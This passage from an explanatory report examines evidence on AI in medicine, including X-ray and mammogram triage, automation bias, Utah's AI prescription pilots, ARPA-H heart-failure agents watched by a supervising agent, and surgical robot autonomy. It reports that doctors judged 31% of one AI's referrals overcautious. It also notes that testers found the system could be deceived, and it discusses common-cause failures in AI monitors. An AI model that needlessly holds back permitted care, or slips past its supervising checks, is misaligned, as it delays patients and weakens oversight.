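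Chest X-rays are harder because they can show dozens of diseases. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, avoids most of the difficulty by reporting only the X-rays on which it finds nothing wrong and leaving the rest to radiologists. It received European certification in 2022. In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues ran it on old X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones (99.1%), while radiologists had noted an abnormality in only 72% in their original reports. But it also flagged most of the normal X-rays. It cleared only 120 of those 429, which was 8% of all the X-rays.

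The program would therefore have reported 130 X-rays as normal, and ten of those (8%) were abnormal, one of them critically. This is consistent with the 99.1% figure because nearly three-quarters of the patients in the sample had something wrong with them. If most patients were healthy, a smaller share of the normal reports would be wrong. A hospital should therefore check the program on its own patients before it lets any report go out unread. The Danish study didn't affect anyone's care, so it can't show what would have happened to the ten patients whose abnormalities the program missed.

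### One reader or two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need the second reader. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

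| | Two readers | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancer diagnoses. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, so the last row, published in January 2026, is more important. It counts the cancers that appeared between a clear scan and the next screening. The 12% drop could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the new system wasn't meaningfully worse.

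A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports removing the second reader from most scans, but not removing both. The scoring program's makers designed its scale so that about a tenth of scans get the top score of 10, but radiologists recalled only about 2% of the women. If the program had recalled everyone with that score without a radiologist's review, thousands of healthy women would have had unnecessary tests.

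### Is a doctor with AI safest?

Wider evidence indicates that a doctor working with AI does not always do better than either alone, though MASAI might suggest otherwise. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were in tasks where people had to make a decision, such as a diagnosis. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

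Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 patients. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects four of the ten errors, and overrules eight correct answers, leaving 86 correct diagnoses. The doctor improves the result only if he corrects more errors than he introduces, which is difficult when nine in ten answers are already right.

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, and the model alone scored about 90%. The test favoured the model because the cases were already neatly summarised, and much of the skill with real patients lies in finding out what belongs in the summary.

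When an AI is wrong, it can make doctors less accurate than they are without it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11 points. The researchers then added images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. These should have exposed the bias, but the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9 points.

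Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced graded 80% correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these fell to 20% and 46%. Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to check its output. Those whose advice from a language model included planted errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none.

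All these studies used written cases or test images, where a mistake harmed no one, so the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain. But its direction was the same in every study. Automation bias makes a doctor who sees the AI's answer first a weaker check than their accuracy alone would suggest.

Doctors help most when they can find out something that the AI can't. Jim Hotaling, a surgeon at University of Utah Health, described one case in FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. An AI tool found a note in a young patient's long medical record that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling asked the patient, who confirmed it, and doctors then treated a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. The tool read more of the record than a busy surgeon could, and Hotaling checked its finding with a source outside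 the record. A single case can't show how often this works.

### Losing the skill

Doctors can take over from a program only if they can still do the work, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

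The study wasn't randomised, and the centres did more of the examinations after the change (1,382, counting those with and without AI) than before it (795), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before the change, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. The results are a reason to worry about skill loss, but they don't prove it.

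That evidence is enough to justify the precaution because it takes little effort. A hospital can schedule some examinations without AI, compare each doctor's results over time, and retrain those whose results decline. It also needs to know how well its staff work without AI because they will have to whenever the software fails.

### Prescriptions in Utah

An agent that treats patients can do more damage than one that advises doctors. Utah lets companies test such agents under contracts in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules. In October 2025 it signed one with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions.

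The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the software renews a prescription. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software looks up her latest prescription in a national database and sends the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks about her condition, side effects and other medicines. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a drug that isn't on an agreed list. The list has about 190 drugs and leaves out painkillers, ADHD medicines and anything patients inject, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

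Human review is supposed to shrink in three phases, but accounts of the phases differ. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, says that doctors approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000. Becker's gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference is important because 250 patients spread evenly over 190 drugs would be only one or two per drug. Even for all the drugs together, by the rule of three, 250 renewals without serious harm are consistent with a true rate of serious harm as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83.

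In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

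Fierce also reports a higher figure, with at least one of two doctors approving 97% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor looked only at the cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. For a fair estimate, the company would also have to send a sample of the approved cases to a second doctor. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the information that its AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they had no way to notice. A better test would have independent doctors interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's recommendation.

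About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to deceive the system.

Seven months after the launch, a doctor still approved every renewal, according to Fierce. The published results therefore describe an AI that prepares decisions for doctors, and provide little evidence of how it would perform without them. The 12-month agreement ended in late October 2026 unless the state extended it.

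In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. As quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", for example to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. In its reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later phases.

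The state has since set up a working group with the board, started an independent evaluation, and removed one drug from the list (two, according to a later news report). It also considered whether to require that the AI have access to the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of that access against the information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the AI is as safe as current practice. But a program that handles every request the same way could repeat one omission across thousands of patients, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard than an individual doctor.

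The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic. It also protects the doctor named on the prescription from professional discipline if his only part in the renewal was to lend his name. This is fairer than blaming a doctor who never saw the patient, but it means his name no longer shows that anyone exercised medical judgement. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and it would be clearer to put the company's name on the prescription. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, thinks the agreement is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state says it has since had the terms and conditions updated to clarify liability.

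In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI write first-time prescriptions. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors review fewer prescriptions over time, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

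Here a new prescription may be safer than a renewal, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the patient can stop using the cream. If one hundred patients had no serious harm, the true rate could still be 3%, which is tolerable for a skin rash but not for a heart drug. The same month, the state approved a second company, August AI, to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says August AI's software will also screen patients for suicide risk. At first, doctors will review renewals before they reach the patient; in later phases, they will review them only afterwards.

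### A supervising agent for heart failure

Prescription renewals leave treatment unchanged, but heart failure treatment needs frequent changes. Doctors have to introduce four kinds of drug and raise the doses over months, checking blood pressure and kidney function at each step. Atman Health (2026), a company developing an agent for this work, says that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. Delay is therefore a serious drawback of requiring a specialist to approve every change. But Atman's co-founder Rahul Deo warns that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department.

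ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, is paying for agents that would make some of these changes themselves. On 9 September 2026 it announced the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build an agent that talks to patients between visits, adjusts their care and contacts the clinical team when necessary. Stanford University will build another agent to supervise these agents.

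Atman and Updoc both separate conversation from treatment. In Atman's design, a language model talks to the patient and reads the records, but a program with more than 9,000 fixed criteria makes the clinical decisions. A rule could block a dose increase if the latest potassium result is too high or too old. Doctors can inspect such a rule, and it gives the same answer every time. As with runtime assurance in robotics, engineers have to verify only the part that can cause harm. But if the language model misunderstands a patient and records the wrong dose, the program will apply its rules consistently to false information.

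TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* describes how Stanford's supervisor is meant to catch unsafe recommendations in three stages. It picks out unusual recommendations, checks them against rules, and then has an auditing agent research them and explain its verdict. The main danger is a common-cause failure, in which the same error misleads both the supervisor and the agent it checks. If a patient's bathroom scale reads three kilograms too low, both may overlook the fluid building up in her body. The supervisor would be a stronger check if it could order a new measurement or consult hospital data that the first agent didn't use.

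There are no clinical results yet. The companies have 24 months to submit their systems to the FDA, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently. Following the same order as the five stages of release, the health system Kaiser Permanente plans to start in shadow mode, where the agent makes recommendations that don't affect care, and then run randomised trials. The trials should measure hospital admissions and deaths as well as agreement with cardiologists, because cardiologists who follow current practice leave most patients on doses that are too low.

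### Surgery

Surgical robots are much less autonomous than their name suggests. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for them:

- Level 0: the robot only follows the surgeon's movements.
- Level 1: it assists, for example by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden area.
- Level 2: it carries out a task that the surgeon chooses, such as a row of stitches.
- Level 3: it proposes plans, and the surgeon selects or approves one.
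- Level 4: it makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises.
- Level 5: it performs a whole operation without a surgeon.

Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) classified 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared by 2023. They put 86% at autonomy level 1, 8% at level 2, 6% at level 3, and none higher.

Researchers have gone further in the laboratory. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported on a robot that performed part of a gallbladder removal without help. The task took 17 steps and required the robot to place clips on a duct and an artery and cut between the clips. The researchers trained it on about 17 hours of demonstrations with pig gallbladders. One AI model processes the camera images and generates instructions in plain language, such as to clip the duct or move an arm slightly to the left, and a second model turns each instruction into movement.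 When a grip fails, the first model can generate an instruction to try again.

The robot completed the sequence on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen before. It corrected its own mistakes but took longer than a surgeon. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs also came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot didn't do the rest of the operation.

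A surgeon could supervise such a robot in a patient only if he had time to stop it before it cut the wrong duct. The robot could pause before each cut, show what it has identified, and wait for his approval, though he doesn't need to approve every movement. A cut is irreversible, and a pause of a few seconds usually does little harm. If an artery starts to bleed, waiting may do more harm, so the team has to decide beforehand whether the robot should press on the wound, withdraw its instruments or hand over to the surgeon. Until tests in living animals show that one of these responses is safe, a surgeon has to be ready to take over at once.

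### What regulators require

Neither the FDA nor the EU generally requires a doctor to approve each action a medical device takes. In both systems, the maker has to show that the device is safe and works for a stated use, and riskier devices need more evidence. The FDA puts implanted defibrillators in class III, its highest-risk class, and puts IDx-DR and automated insulin software in class II.

A 2016 American law exempts some software from FDA regulation if it only advises health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can review the reasons for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA took a more relaxed view of the exemption, including for some programs that offer only one recommendation. The exemption relies on doctors checking the advice when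 they can. The trials with faulty advice give reason to doubt that they will, so a hospital that buys exempt software should test how its own doctors respond to wrong recommendations.

The FDA can also approve planned changes to a program in advance if the maker specifies what will change and how it will test the new version. Other significant changes need a new review. These rules let makers improve their software without assuming that evidence about the old version applies to every new one.

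It is unclear how the FDA will treat AI that prescribes. The FDA regulates devices, while the states license the people who practise medicine, and an agent like Doctronic's seems to be a device that practises medicine. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. The agency could change that enforcement decision.

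In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to IIb if an error could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices that both diagnose and treat, such as closed-loop systems, are in class III. An outside body must assess devices in all these classes before they are sold. The AI Act's oversight requirements will also apply from August 2028.

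### Approval for accuracy and approval for consent

Better evidence can make it unnecessary for a doctor to check whether a decision is medically right, but the patient must still consent, because she is entitled to refuse even a treatment that would work.

When a patient is dying of cancer, her implanted defibrillator may correctly detect a lethal rhythm and shock her again and again. Nathan Goldstein and colleagues (2004) interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. Doctors had discussed switching off the shocks with only 27 of the patients, and eight received a shock in the last minutes of life. The devices had worked as designed, but doctors often hadn't talked with patients about what they wanted, and a more accurate device wouldn't have changed that. A patient who accepts a defibrillator should know that she can have the shocks switched off, and her doctor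 should ask again whether she wants them when her condition changes.

The question is harder when the patient can't speak. Relatives or other representatives then usually decide for her. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies and found that representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Some ethicists propose software that would predict a patient's preferences from her earlier statements and the choices of similar people. If the software were right 85% of the time, following it would arguably respect patients more than following their families would.

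That is a good argument for showing the prediction to the family, but a weaker argument for letting software decide. A prediction based on similar people can be accurate on average without using anything this patient believed. Families can also explain why she might have wanted something unusual, and many patients want their relatives to have a say even if they sometimes get it wrong. Someone also has to be able to answer for the decision to the people grieving.

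The second column of the table below covers whether the decision is medically right, and its entries could change as evidence improves. The third covers what the patient is entitled to decide, regardless of the evidence.

| Action | Approval needed for accuracy | Approval needed for consent or values |
|---|---|---|
| Report a chest X-ray as normal | None for the clearest cases, if the hospital has tested the program on its own patients and audits a sample | The patient agrees to the X-ray |
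| Read a screening mammogram | One radiologist for most scans and two for the riskiest | The woman decides whether to attend |
| Test for diabetic eye disease | None, for the kind of patient in the trial | The patient decides whether to take the test and see a specialist |
| Shock a heart in fibrillation | None, because nobody could respond in time | The patient agrees to the device and can have the shocks switched off |
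| Adjust insulin through a pump | None, within limits that the patient and doctor set | The patient agrees to the system and can turn it off |
| Prescribe a mild acne cream | A doctor at first, then an audit | The patient decides whether to use it |
| Renew a long-term prescription | A doctor, until independent evidence covers that kind of drug | The patient asks for the renewal and can stop |
| Change the dose of a heart drug | A doctor, until randomised trials show that the agent is safe | The patient agrees to the aims and accepts the side effects |
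| Cut a duct or artery during surgery | A surgeon, who confirms each cut | The patient agrees to the operation and to the robot's part in it |
| Choose between surgery and living with a condition | A doctor, who checks the diagnosis and the likely results | The patient decides |
| Withdraw life-sustaining treatment | Doctors, who confirm the outlook | The patient decides, or the person who may lawfully decide for her |
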